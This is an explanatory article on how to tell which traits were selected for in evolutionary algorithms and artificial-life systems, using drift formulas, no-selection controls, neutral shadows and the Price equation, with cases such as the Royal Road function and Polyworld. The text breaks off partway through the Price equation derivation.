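# How to tell which traits were selected in evolved AI systems

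## Why a common trait need not be a selected one

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that searches for good solutions to a problem by imitating biological evolution. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies some with small changes, discards others, and repeats the cycle, often for hundreds of rounds. The candidates may be strings of bits, computer programs, neural network designs, or controllers for walking robots.

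By the end of a run, the surviving candidates usually resemble one another. For example, every program may contain the same loop, or every robot may begin its walk with a hop. A shared feature has often spread because it made candidates better at the task. But a feature can also become universal by luck, because the system's way of changing candidates keeps producing it, or because it happened to be in the same candidate as something useful. The final population can look the same in all of these cases.

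### A run, step by step

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) says that evolution happens wherever replication, variation and selection occur together, with or without DNA. A computer replicates a candidate by copying a data structure in memory, and varies it by randomly altering parts of the copy. For selection, the researcher usually writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate. To evolve a gait for a legged robot, a researcher might score each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls.

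The classic design is the genetic algorithm. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, ran one on strings of 64 bits, each string serving as a genome. A run goes like this:

1. The program fills a population with random strings (128 of them in these experiments).
2. It computes a score for each string.
3. It picks parents at random, with the odds tilted towards high scorers. Here the researchers capped the tilt, so that no string could expect more than 1.5 copies of itself.
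4. It applies crossover to some pairs of parents (70% of them here), cutting both strings at the same point and swapping the pieces.
5. It applies mutation, flipping each bit with a small probability. At the rate of 0.005 used here, mutation changes about 27% of the strings in each generation.
6. The new strings replace the old ones, which completes a generation, and the program returns to step 2.

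Step 3 chooses strings to copy at random, with better strings more likely to be chosen. A good string can still leave no copies while a mediocre one leaves several, and this randomness causes most of the trouble with chance.

Some systems have no written fitness score. Digital organisms, for example, copy themselves and compete for processor time or memory, and the researcher has to count offspring to learn which are doing well.

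Here, a trait is any measurable property of a candidate, such as the length of a program, a pattern in its code, or a way of moving. Fitness is a candidate's expected number of offspring. The score usually determines fitness, but the two are different numbers. For example, a string that scores 16 leaves more copies on average when its rivals score 8 than when they score 32.

### Four explanations for the same hop

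Suppose hopping was rare at the beginning of a run, but by the end every robot starts with a hop. Hopping may have been selected because it carries robots farther, so that hoppers score higher and leave more offspring.

Alternatively, the hop may make no difference to the distance, and hoppers may have been chosen as parents more often by chance. Biologists call this drift, a change in a trait's frequency caused by chance in which individuals leave offspring.

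A trait may also become common because mutations are more likely to produce it than to remove it, which is called variation bias. If many different changes to a controller produce a hop and few remove one, hopping will accumulate even without selection. For example, if a non-hopper is three times as likely to mutate into a hopper as the reverse, and there is no selection, the expected share of hoppers settles at three quarters, whatever it was at the start.

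The hop may have arisen in a robot that also had an unusually good stride. Copying passes on the whole genome, so the two traits would have spread together, which is called hitchhiking. A hitchhiking trait can be neutral or even harmful, as long as the benefit of the trait it spreads with outweighs the harm. The hop could also be a by-product of the stride itself, if a good stride needs a hard push off the ground and an observer sees that push as a hop. Crossover or a later mutation can separate a hitchhiking trait from the useful one, but a by-product will keep appearing as long as its cause does.

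These causes mix. Biased mutation may supply the hops, and luck may then spread one of them.

### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober supplied the usual vocabulary for traits that occur together. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), he illustrates it with a toy, a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. Balls of several sizes start at the top. When the cylinder is shaken, the smallest balls fall to the bottom, and the others stop at the discs whose holes are too small for them.

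*From Toys to Games*, a later paper on the example, describes the toy's balls as differing in colour as well as size. If all the smallest balls are the same colour, shaking the toy collects that colour at the bottom. There has been selection *of* the colour but selection *for* small size, because a small ball painted a different colour would still fall to the bottom.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait when its owners have higher average fitness than the rest, for whatever reason. A trait that spreads by drift alone meets neither condition, because its owners left more offspring by chance, without having higher average fitness.

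Sober was answering the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had argued that when two traits always occur together, nothing in nature settles which of them selection is for. Fodor thought that only a mind that chooses, or a law about which trait is fitter, could settle it, and that nature contains neither. But he allowed that a simple sorting machine can select for one of two such traits. If its round holes let through only round marbles, and all the round marbles happen to be red, the machine's structure makes it a sorter for shape. Sober replied that nature has mechanisms too, and that claims about selection for a trait are ordinary causal claims, like those biologists test when they study resistance to DDT in pests. Whoever is right about nature, an evolutionary algorithm resembles the sorting machine, because its selection mechanism is code that a researcher can test on an individual with one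 trait but not the other.

The vocabulary does not remove every difficulty, because a trait can raise fitness and still fail to become common. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, discusses another of Sober's cases, in which one type of organism is more vulnerable to disease and another to predators, and the two weaknesses cancel exactly. Neither type is fitter than the other, although resistance to disease and resistance to predators both help. The same can happen when a score rewards accuracy and penalises length. An accurate long program may tie with a less accurate short one, and we then cannot tell from their frequencies that either property mattered.

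Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a trait. *The natures of selection* argues that there is no principled way to determine which features of a population contribute to fitness. This is a practical problem for someone studying an evolved program, because the code has countless describable properties and a test can only compare the ones somebody thought to name.

### How far luck can carry a trait

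Suppose a population has 100 haploid candidates, meaning that each carries a single copy of its genome, and each generation entirely replaces the last. A neutral mutation, one with no effect on fitness, appears in one candidate. Eventually, the whole population will descend from just one of those 100 candidates. Because the mutation is neutral, each of the 100 is equally likely to be that ancestor, so the mutation takes over the population with probability 1/100.

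Even if each new neutral mutation has only a one per cent chance of taking over the population, many can do so over a long run. If ten arise in every generation, one will take over every ten generations on average, or about fifty in a run of 500 generations.

Now give the mutation an advantage, so that its owner can expect 5% more offspring than the others. For a single new variant with advantage *s* in a population of *N*, the chance of taking over is

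(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)),

a standard result that *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* sets out. With *s* = 0.05 and *N* = 100 it comes to about 9.5%. The mutation is useful, and more than nine times out of ten it disappears anyway, usually while it still has only a few carriers. The formula also works for harmful mutations. One that costs its owner 1% of its offspring still takes over about 0.3% of the time, roughly a third as often as a neutral one.

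A useful mutation is therefore about nine and a half times as likely to take over as a neutral one, but most takeovers can still be neutral if neutral mutations are much more common. Suppose 95 of every 100 new mutations are neutral and 5 carry the 5% advantage. Treating each mutation in isolation, we expect 0.95 neutral takeovers and 0.48 useful ones, so about two thirds of the traits that became universal would have given no advantage.

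The more common a neutral variant is at the start, the more likely it is to spread to the whole population by chance. One that starts in half the population has an even chance. The average wait until it reaches either 0% or 100% is −2N[p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p)] generations, where *p* is the starting share. For *N* = 100 candidates and *p* = 0.5, that is about 139 generations. *Species diversity in a metacommunity with patches connected by periodic coalescence* (2019) tested the formula in 10,000 simulation runs with 128 individuals. The mean was 175 generations, close to the predicted 177, though many runs last longer than the average. The formula assumes that no new mutation occurs at the same site. Frequent mutation keeps bringing the lost version back, so the population may stay mixed.

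Mitchell and colleagues give an example from optimisation in which the score has two equally high peaks, one at 0 and one at 1. An ordinary genetic algorithm samples both at first and then converges on one through drift. Somebody who saw only a final population with every member at 1 might look for a flaw in 0 that doesn't exist.

### The selection scheme sets the rate of drift

These figures depend on how the program picks parents and makes room for offspring. In *Genetic Drift in Genetic Algorithm Selection Schemes*, Rogers and Prügel-Bennett calculate how much of the population's variance in scores survives a round of copying when scores have no influence on who reproduces. The result depends on *V*, the variance in the number of copies that a member leaves. In a population of *P* members, the expected variance in scores after one round is 1 − V/(P − 1) times the variance before it. If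 every member leaves exactly one copy, *V* is zero and there is no drift. The more the number of copies varies between members, the faster the population becomes uniform. The derivation would work for any number assigned to the members, so it covers neutral traits as well as scores.

In a generational scheme, where the program draws a whole new population at once, each generation keeps 1 − 1/*P* of the variance. A steady-state scheme repeatedly copies one random member over another. After *P* copies, or one generation's worth of births, about 1 − 2/*P* of the variance remains, so drift runs twice as fast. Only births are random in the generational scheme, since every member is replaced each generation. The steady-state scheme also makes deaths random, and these contribute exactly half of *V*.

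Faster drift makes it harder for useful mutations to take over. Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, derived the chance of takeover for any fraction of the population replaced per step. For 100 candidates, the two sets of formulas give:

| Replaced at each step | Neutral variance left after 100 generations | Chance that a new variant with a 5% advantage takes over |
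|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37% | 9.5% |
| Half | 22% | 6.5% |
| One candidate | 14% | 4.9% |

*Haldane's formula in Cannings models* analyses Haldane's formula, a rule of thumb that gives nearly the same results. Under this formula, a useful mutation's chance of taking over is about 2s divided by the variance in offspring number, which is 10% when that variance is 1 and 5% when it is 2. A neutral mutation's chance stays at 1/100 under all three schemes, because the argument from equal ancestors doesn't depend on their details. In the example with 95 neutral mutations for every 5 useful ones, switching from the generational to the steady-state scheme therefore raises the neutral share of takeovers from two thirds to about four fifths.

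Rogers and Prügel-Bennett also modelled a scheme in which drift runs at only half the generational rate. It duplicates every member and then keeps a random half of the copies, so no member can leave more than two, and the number left varies less between members. They also compared schemes on the task of evolving strings with as many 1s as possible, using a population of 50 and weak selection. The steady-state version improved as fast as the generational one at first, then lost its variety sooner and levelled off at a lower average score. Their steady-state result assumes random deletion, so it doesn't cover programs that always delete the worst member.

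A system that tests many candidates can still drift like a small population. *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs* (Doerr and Zheng, 2019) studies algorithms that keep no lasting population and instead store, for each bit, the probability that a new candidate carries a 1. One of them draws a batch of candidates, keeps the best few, and resets each probability to the frequency of 1s in those it kept. For a neutral bit, the expected time until the probability reaches 0 or 1 is proportional to the number kept and does not depend on the number drawn. If the algorithm tests 10,000 candidates per round and keeps 20, it drifts like a population of 20, and by the formula above a neutral bit that starts at 50% will settle in about 28 rounds.

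### Hitchhiking on the Royal Road

Hitchhiking appeared unexpectedly in an experiment that Mitchell and colleagues designed to show genetic algorithms at their best. Their Royal Road function divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight bits. A block earns 8 points if all its bits are 1 and none otherwise. Completing an adjacent pair of blocks earns a bonus of 16 points, completing a half earns 32, and completing the full string earns 64. In principle, crossover should combine finished blocks from different parents, and the bonuses should provide intermediate steps toward the full string.

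To measure how much the intermediate bonuses helped, the researchers removed them and ran the algorithm again. Over 50 runs of each version, it reached the perfect string faster without the bonuses, in an average of 427 generations, down from 590. The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers attribute this to the bonus for completing both of the first two blocks. A string that completes them scores 8 + 8 + 16 = 32, while a string with one finished block elsewhere scores 8. Descendants of the first string fill nearly the whole population within a few generations, and they inherit whatever bits it had in its other half, including many zeros. Finished blocks that other strings had in that half disappear. The researchers saw this when they plotted the share of the population that carried each block: as the pair of blocks spread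 rapidly, one or more of the separate blocks declined, sometimes to nothing. Without the bonus, the same string scores only 16, and competing strings last longer.

The zeros are a very clear case of selection of a trait without selection for it. No zero in the string earns a point, and each one prevents its block from earning points. Yet the zeros were nearly universal for a while.

A follow-up paper, *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (Mitchell, Holland and Forrest), dropped all the bonuses and compared the genetic algorithm with a much simpler method. Random-mutation hill climbing keeps a single string, flips one random bit at a time, and accepts the change unless the score falls. Averaged over 200 runs, it found the perfect string after 6,179 evaluations of the score. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334. The paper attributed the genetic algorithm's slower performance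 "at least in part" to hitchhiking. The comparison supports little more than that, because the two methods differ in many other ways. *The Royal Road Not Taken* (Howard and Sheppard, 2004) reopened the question and noted that several explanations were in circulation.

Reducing hitchhiking on purpose would give better evidence. Mitchell and colleagues put 24 meaningless bits between neighbouring blocks so that crossover could separate them more easily, raised the population to 2,000, and shrank the rewards so that no string could take over quickly. Hitchhiking fell markedly, and the population kept all eight blocks throughout each run. But these runs were preliminary, and because they combined all three changes, they don't show how much each contributed.

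### What a recorded run offers

The plots of rising and falling blocks illustrate an advantage that researchers who study evolved programs have over most biologists. A program can save every genome in a run, along with its parents and its score. Jeler notes that an individual's exact fitness is difficult or impossible to know in nature, but in a genetic algorithm anyone with the scores and the rule for picking parents can calculate it. Researchers can also reproduce a run by using the same code and random seed, then alter one thing and see what changes.

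Reading the score function is usually not enough to tell which traits were selected for. It is nearly enough on the Royal Road, because the designers wrote the valuable blocks into the formula. Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealised algorithm with the list of blocks built in, but noted that it is useless in practice, since an ordinary search has only the scores of whole strings to go on. The person reading the results is usually in the same position. A formula that measures how far a robot walks has no term for hopping. It gives the whole robot one number, and whether hopping raised or lowered that number depends on the legs, the floor and the rest of the controller. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers often discover they had asked for something far different from what they thought. Finding out what a score favoured therefore takes a comparison, either with a control run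 that picks parents at random or, using a piece of algebra called the Price equation, between the offspring counts of candidates with more of the trait and those with less.

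## Control runs in which fitness has no effect

Repeating a run without selection can show what selection contributed to it. In a no-selection control, the program chooses parents or survivors at random and keeps everything else the same, including the mutation rate, the crossover and the way it creates the starting population. (The nearest equivalent for a trained language model is to give it rewards at random.) A trait that becomes common in the control did not need selection to spread. Such a control played a part in a dispute in the early 1990s over whether evolution favours systems at the "edge of chaos".

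### Rules that gather in the middle

The dispute concerned cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update together, over and over, by the same rule. Here each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of three neighbours on each side. These seven cells can form 128 patterns, so a rule is a table of 128 bits, one output for each pattern. The fraction of 1s in the table is called λ (lambda). The computer scientist Chris Langton had found that rules with λ near 0 usually settle quickly into a fixed pattern, and that rules tend towards disorder as λ rises to 1/2. He suspected that the rules capable of complex computation lie in between, near the transition to chaos.

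Norman Packard tested this idea by evolving rules for a task. Given a random row, the automaton had to turn every cell to 1 if the row started with more 1s than 0s, and every cell to 0 if it started with fewer. The final rules clustered around λ ≈ 0.24 and λ ≈ 0.83, close to where he estimated the transitions to chaos lie, at about 0.25 and 0.80. There are two transitions because swapping 0s and 1s turns any rule into its mirror image. Packard concluded that evolution tends to select rules near these transitions.

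Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could, though they lacked some of Packard's settings. They made 30 runs of 100 generations, with 100 rules in each generation, starting from rules spread evenly between λ = 0 and λ = 1. A rule's score was the share of cells that ended with the right value, averaged over 300 starting rows. The best 50 rules in each generation survived unchanged, and new rules made by crossover and mutation replaced the other 50. The final rules formed two groups, as Packard's had, but much closer to the middle, in the histogram bins around 0.43 and 0.57, and none lay near the supposed transitions.

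For the control, the researchers did another 30 runs in which the program picked the 50 survivors at random, without calculating a score. By generation 10, most of the rules had gathered around λ = 1/2, and they clustered more tightly as the runs went on.

The rules gathered near λ = 1/2 because most possible rules are there. Vastly more tables have 64 ones and 64 zeros than have 115 ones and 13 zeros, and about 57% of all rules have a λ between 0.47 and 0.53. Mutation moves rules towards this middle range. In a table with λ = 0.9, for example, a random flip is nearly nine times as likely to remove a 1 as to add one. But with an average of 3.8 flips per new rule, and half the population new in each generation, mutation would have closed only about a quarter of the gap to 1/2 in ten generations. Crossover must have closed much of the rest, because joining part of a table full of 1s to part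 of a table full of 0s usually gives a table with a λ in between.

Mitchell and colleagues call this movement "drift", but they use the word for the effects of mutation and crossover as well as for chance in which rules survive. Most of the movement is variation bias. If chance survival were the only cause, each run would end up full of copies of one of its starting rules, and the rules pooled from all 30 runs would still be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

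### What the control leaves for selection

Up to about generation 35, the runs with selection looked much like the control, except that the rules gathered in the middle faster. Selection was probably helping to move them there. The first real improvement in a run was typically a rule that outputs 0 for most patterns with a majority of 0s and 1 for most patterns with a majority of 1s. Such rules raised the best score from about 0.5 to between 0.6 and 0.7, and they have a λ near 1/2. The control shows only that variation bias would have been enough to move the rules to the middle without selection.

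After that the two sets of runs diverged. In the selected runs the central peak shrank, and by generation 65 there was a dip at 1/2 with a peak on either side. The control never produced a similar pattern, so it does need selection. Each selected run ended up on one side or the other, 14 below 1/2 and 16 above.

The researchers worked out why by watching the evolved rules run. One successful strategy turns the row to 0s unless it contains a large block of 1s, in which case it makes the block grow. A low λ suits this strategy because it keeps the rule from creating a block of 1s by mistake. The other strategy swaps the roles of 0s and 1s and works better with a high λ. The control could show only that the score had something to do with the split, not why.

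New offspring can make this kind of comparison less clear. Half of each final population was rules that had not yet undergone selection, and variation had moved many of them back to the middle. When the researchers counted only the 50 survivors of each run, the central bin was half as high.

Packard's own result remains unexplained. Fewer than one rule in a billion has a λ of 0.24 or less, so an unselected population would almost never end up there under this kind of mutation and crossover. Something in Packard's algorithm must have kept the rules there despite mutation and crossover, but it wasn't necessarily the score. His program penalised new rules that were too similar to existing ones, but when Mitchell and colleagues added a comparable penalty in 20 runs, the histogram barely changed. Packard did not report how well the rules in his two clusters scored.

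The symmetry of the task and the failure to reproduce the clusters are therefore stronger evidence against his interpretation than the control is. A table with more 0s than 1s will sometimes remove 1s from a row in which they are the majority, which can lead to the wrong answer, so the best rules should have a λ near 1/2. A rule that other researchers designed by hand, with a λ of exactly 1/2, scored about 0.98, and no evolved rule scored above 0.95.

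### A shadow for systems without a score

Many artificial-life systems have no scoring step that a researcher could replace with a random draw. In Echo, a model by the computer scientist John Holland, agents gather resources, fight, trade and exchange genes, and they reproduce once they have enough resources to copy their genomes. Removing selection would mean removing the gathering and fighting that determine when agents reproduce and die, which would also change how the population grows and shrinks.

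Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, avoided this problem by using a neutral shadow, a second population that follows the birth and death schedule of a real Echo run. Whenever a birth occurs in Echo, a random member of the shadow reproduces, with the same mutation rate, and whenever a death occurs, a random member of the shadow dies. Members of the shadow have only a genotype, meaning a particular version of the whole genome. They have no location, gather nothing and fight nobody, so one genotype can outlast another only by luck.

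The researchers wanted to know whether Echo keeps producing useful new genotypes. They gave each genotype a counter that goes up by one for every time step the genotype exists, on the theory that useful genotypes last longer. They called this count the genotype's activity.

Some genotypes last a long time by luck, so their counts have to be compared with those in the shadow. Low counts were more common in the shadow and high counts in Echo. In one run, the two curves crossed at about 210,000, a count equally likely to have come from either population. The researchers set their threshold, *a*₀, slightly lower, at 170,000, and treated counts between 170,000 and 250,000 as signs of a new adaptation. This standard is lenient because a count just above *a*₀ is still a little more typical of the shadow, so they also checked that Echo had more activity in this range than the shadow did.

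The outcome depended on Echo's settings. When agents rarely interacted and needed few resources to stay alive, genotypes lasted about as long in Echo as in the shadow. When agents interacted often and needed more resources, genotypes lasted much longer in Echo, and new ones kept reaching the threshold. Raw counts can be misleading at extreme mutation rates. With almost no mutation, a single genotype fills the population and its counter climbs for as long as the run lasts. The shadow's counter climbs just as fast, so the climb isn't evidence of adaptation. With a mutation at nearly every birth, hardly any genotype in either population has a second copy, so selection can't preserve genotypes.

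The researcher decides how much of the original system to keep in a shadow. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, built a neutral version of Evita, a grid of computer programs that copy themselves. They kept the grid and the rule that a new program replaces its parent's oldest neighbour, and changed only the choice of parent, which they made random. Such details can matter, because a genotype on a grid has to spread from neighbour to neighbour. That alone can let rival genotypes coexist for a long time. If the shadow had no grid, their survival would look like a result of selection.

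A full shadow also requires a log of every birth and death. Rechtsteiner and Bedau, in *A Generic Neutral Model for Measuring Excess Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, tried a simpler model that keeps the population size and birth rate constant at the real run's averages. They tested it on a simulation in which bugs evolve ways of staying on a thin strip of food. In a typical run, the simpler model and a full shadow gave almost the same results. Both had about four times as many genotypes alive at once as the real run, and their genotypes were much shorter-lived.

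They express the difference as excess activity, which is (observed − neutral) / neutral. If the average count in the real run is ten times the neutral count, the excess is 9. They warn that this number doesn't measure how well adapted the bugs are. A population can accumulate excess activity simply by keeping an old adaptation for a long time.

The opposite can also happen when selection makes genotypes short-lived. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a toy world in which parasites do well by matching their hosts' genomes, and hosts do well by avoiding a match. A successful host soon becomes the main target, so selection keeps replacing the current winners. The average count was lower than in the shadow, although selection was acting throughout. Maley suggested looking instead for young genotypes that already have more copies than a shadow would give them.

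### Restarting the shadow

In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon applied the shadow test to Geb, a simulated world of up to 400 agents whose genes specify how their neural networks grow. Geb passed and was the first artificial system in which adaptive activity seemed to grow without limit. Channon then argued that a weakness in the test made the result inconclusive.

The shadow starts out identical to the real population, but the two become very different over millions of time steps. Genes in the real population come to resemble one another, so mutations there are more likely than mutations in the shadow to turn one successful gene into another. By then the shadow shows the effects of random selection on a population unlike the real one.

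The threshold had also caused trouble. The two curves crossed at a count of about 142,000, but counts of that size were common in the shadow by the end of the run, so Channon had to raise the lower limit to 280,000 to screen out most of them.

In a later paper, *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon restarted the shadow every 1,000 time steps. At each restart, the shadow becomes a copy of the real population, then evolves under random selection until the next restart. Just before each restart, the program checks which genes are present in each population. A gene gains a point if the real population has kept it and the shadow has lost it, and loses a point in the reverse case. If both have kept it, its total stays the same.

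A gene with no effect on fitness is as likely to lose a point as to gain one, so its total should fluctuate around zero. If the lowest total in a run is −10, chance can evidently move a total 10 points from zero, so only totals above +10 are good evidence that a gene is useful. In 20 runs no total fell as low as −30, so Channon used 30 as the threshold for all of them. Five of the runs failed because the population died out or stopped reproducing. In the others, the median gene's total typically kept growing, and new genes kept passing the threshold.

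A shadow that runs from the start shows how a population would have evolved without selection, while a restarted shadow shows whether selection is currently preserving a gene in the population that actually evolved. The restarted version is usually more useful for studying a particular trait, but its results depend on the interval between restarts. Geb's agents had nearly 97,000 births in every 1,000 time steps, enough to replace a population of 400 about 240 times. In that time even the most successful genes often disappeared from the shadow. With a much shorter interval, most genes would survive in both populations and nearly all the totals would stay near zero.

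### Flow-Lenia's measure of activity

A shadow run copies births and deaths, but some systems have neither. Flow-Lenia, a relative of the cellular automaton, simulates a fixed amount of matter that flows around a grid and forms blobs that move, divide and merge. In *Flow-Lenia*, Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) attach to the matter a list of numbers that influences how it moves. Each distinct list counts as a species. When matter from several species flows into the same cell, one species takes over all of it, and a species that brought more matter has better odds. Mutations change the numbers in small patches of the grid.

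The researchers track the species with a measure called non-neutral activity, which Droop and Hickinbotham had proposed in 2012. Whenever a species' share of the matter rises from one record to the next, its activity increases by

(total matter) × (rise in share)².

Falls in share add nothing, and a species' score goes back to zero if it disappears. Suppose the total is 1,000. A species that jumps from 10% to 12% gains 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4. If it makes the same climb in 20 equal steps, it gains only 0.02 in all. It gains nothing more while it stays at 12%. The measure is meant to capture change, and it excludes species that merely persist.

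The name is misleading, however, because a species can also gain share by luck. A species whose share fluctuates between 10% and 12% scores 0.4 on every rise, despite making no lasting gain. The formula therefore excludes stasis but not drift. Separating drift from selection would need a neutral version of Flow-Lenia, such as one in which all the species move in the same way and differ only in their labels.

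Plantec and colleagues point to two other signs of selection in Flow-Lenia, but a neutral population can produce both. When they plot the species' numbers over time, the points form a branching tree, which they take as evidence that some species are fitter than others. The number of species also rises less than in proportion to the mutation rate, which they attribute to competition. In Rechtsteiner and Bedau's model, an unselected population spreads and clusters at random places in the space of genotypes. Its number of genotypes also levels off at high mutation rates, because it can't exceed the number of individuals. There may well be selection in Flow-Lenia, but these observations don't establish it.

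### Brain complexity in Polyworld

Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, used a neutral shadow to study whether selection increases a single trait, the complexity of brains. Their agents lived in Polyworld, a simulated world where they see, move, eat, fight and mate under the control of neural networks. The agents' genes determine the structure of these networks.

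The researchers first ran Polyworld normally and recorded every birth and death. Then they ran it again from the same start in "lockstep mode", where births and deaths happened at the same times but the agents that reproduced or died were chosen at random. Unlike the members of Echo's shadow, these agents still lived in the world, saw their surroundings and acted, but their actions didn't affect their chances of reproducing. The researchers did 10 such pairs of runs, each run lasting 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations.

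The measure of complexity was

C = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | the other neurons).

H(X) is the entropy of the whole network, which measures in bits how varied its activity is. Each term in the sum is the part of one neuron's activity that cannot be predicted from the other neurons. Suppose two neurons switch on and off at random, independently of each other. Together they have 2 bits of entropy, and neither neuron is predictable from the other, so C is 0. If they always switch together, the total is 1 bit and each neuron is fully predictable from the other, so C is 1. C is high only when the neurons' activity is both varied and coordinated.

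During roughly the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without it. The starting agents had very simple brains and could not sustain their numbers, so they had a lot of room to improve. Complexity under selection then levelled off at about 0.275, while complexity in the control kept rising, overtook it by about step 7,000 and settled at about 0.33. The control was significantly higher from about step 8,000 to the end.

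Complexity rose in the control too, and in the end it rose further than in the runs with selection. Without the control, the whole rise might have been credited to selection. The starting brains were close to the minimum size, so random changes mostly made them more complex. Complexity in the control levelled off when about half the bits in the genome were 1s, much as the unselected cellular automata had gathered at λ = 1/2. Biologists such as Daniel McShea call this kind of rise "passive" and a rise caused by selection "driven".

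Yaeger and colleagues interpret the later part of the runs as selection for stability. They argue that the agents had found a good enough way of living and most changes to it were harmful, so selection kept complexity where it was. Genomes stayed much more uniform under selection than in the control, which supports this interpretation. In three of the ten selected runs, complexity rose again after step 20,000 to about the level of the control, apparently because a new behaviour had appeared.

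This is plausible, but complexity itself may have made no difference. Selection could have preserved the genes for a useful behaviour, and those genes happened to produce brains of a certain complexity. In that case, there was selection of this level of complexity without selection for it.

The measurement may also explain part of the gap. C depends on what a brain did during the agent's life, which depends on what the agent saw, and selection did not favour sensible behaviour in the control. The researchers did not expect this to have a consistent effect. But when they rewarded complexity directly in another experiment, it rose to about 0.9 and the agents spun around, which the researchers suspect made the input to their brains more informative. If spinning can raise C, aimless behaviour in the control might raise it too. Showing the same recorded scenes to brains from both sets of runs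 would test this.

The threshold for statistical significance was also somewhat low. The researchers called a difference significant when the *t* statistic passed 1.833, the 5% threshold for a difference in a direction chosen beforehand. But the difference changed direction during the runs, and the 5% threshold for a difference in either direction is 2.262.

### Programs that grow

In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs, usually in the form of trees, and crossover swaps a branch of one program for a branch of another. The programs tend to grow longer, often without working better, a problem known as bloat. In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) evolved programs that guide a simulated ant along a trail of food. They compared runs with and without selection and concluded that selection causes the growth.

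Programs don't grow under crossover alone, because swapping branches only moves code from one program to another. If both offspring enter the population, the total amount of code stays the same.

Programs may grow longer even if length itself doesn't improve their scores. Langdon and Poli argue that a search eventually runs out of easy improvements, and from then on it mostly finds programs that score the same as existing ones. There are usually many more long programs with a given score than short ones, because there are so many ways to add code that does nothing. The search is therefore likely to find and keep long programs.

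Selection can lengthen programs without rewarding length. Suppose a task needs at least 10 instructions, and any further instructions make no difference. Two programs of 20 instructions swap branches, producing one of 5 and one of 35. Their average length is still 20. The program of 5 instructions can't do the task and leaves no offspring, so the average length among programs that reproduce is 35. Selection removed a program that was too short but did not favour 35 instructions over 20, since programs of either length do the task equally well.

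Another common explanation is that useless code protects programs during crossover. If most of a program's branches don't matter, crossover is less likely to break it, so it leaves more working descendants. If that is right, selection does favour length, even though length isn't part of the score. Both explanations predict that programs will grow with selection but not without it, so the control can't show which is right.

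### How controls underestimate luck

One control run is rarely enough, since luck affects the control as well. Controls are often quick to run because the program can skip scoring, which tends to be the slowest part of a run. A researcher might run 99 controls and rank all 100 runs, including the real one, by how strongly they show the trait. If selection made no difference, the real run would be like any of the others and would have only a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first.

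This reasoning assumes that luck is equally strong in the real run and in the controls, but it is often stronger in the real run. Under strong selection, a few parents can produce most of the next generation, and their neutral traits spread with them. If 10 candidates out of 100 leave ten offspring each and the rest leave none, a trait with no connection to the score loses about 9% of its variance in that generation, by the formula of Rogers and Prügel-Bennett. It loses only 1% when the program draws every parent at random. A neutral trait can therefore take over much sooner in the real run than in a control, and the difference will look like selection for the trait. Neutral shadows have the same problem because they copy the number of births in the real run, but not how unevenly those births were divided among parents.

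A better control would keep the real family sizes but assign them at random. Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, does something similar with Ecolab, a model of many species whose populations grow and shrink according to a set of equations. At each update, the shadow receives the same population changes as the real model, but shuffled among its species, so booms and crashes fall on species at random. Earlier studies of Ecolab had used an arbitrary cut-off of 10 individuals. Standish raised it to 50 because activity between 10 and 50 was about equally common in the shadow and the real model.

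Even shuffling doesn't fully reproduce the luck of a real run. In a real run, a good candidate's offspring are usually good too, so they carry its neutral traits through many generations. In a shuffled shadow, the lineages with the most offspring change from one generation to the next.

The zeros on the Royal Road spread this way. In control runs without selection, each bit would be a 0 in about half the population on average, whereas under selection some zeros became nearly universal. The comparison would correctly show that selection was involved, but not that the zeros were harmful. Finding that out would require comparing candidates within the selected run that had the same finished blocks. Those that still had the zeros would have left fewer offspring, on average, than those that had completed another block.

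## Measuring the link between a trait and fitness

A researcher can also check within a single run whether candidates with more of a trait left more offspring than those with less. In 1970 George Price published an equation that makes this comparison exact. It splits the change in a trait's average over one generation into two parts. One comes from differences in how many offspring the parents leave, and the other from differences in the trait between parents and their offspring.

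### The Price equation in steps

Suppose there are *N* parents. Parent *i* has trait value *zᵢ*, such as a program length, and leaves *wᵢ* offspring. Its offspring have an average trait value of *zᵢ* + *dᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is the change made by mutation or crossover. The average number of offspring per parent is *w̄*, and *wᵢ*/*w̄* is the parent's relative fitness. The derivation in Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, goes roughly like this:

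1. The parents' mean is the average of *zᵢ*.
2. A parent with twice the relative fitness counts twice as much in the next generation, so the offspring's mean is the average of (*wᵢ*/*w̄*)(*zᵢ* + *dᵢ*).
3. Subtracting the first mean from the second gives the average of (*wᵢ*/*w̄*)*zᵢ*, minus the average of *zᵢ*, plus the average of (*wᵢ*/*w̄*)*dᵢ*.
4. Relative fitness has an average of 1, so the first two of these quantities together are the covariance of relative fitness and the trait.

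The change in the mean is therefore

Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + average of (w/w̄)d.

The covariance is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second part is the transmission term.

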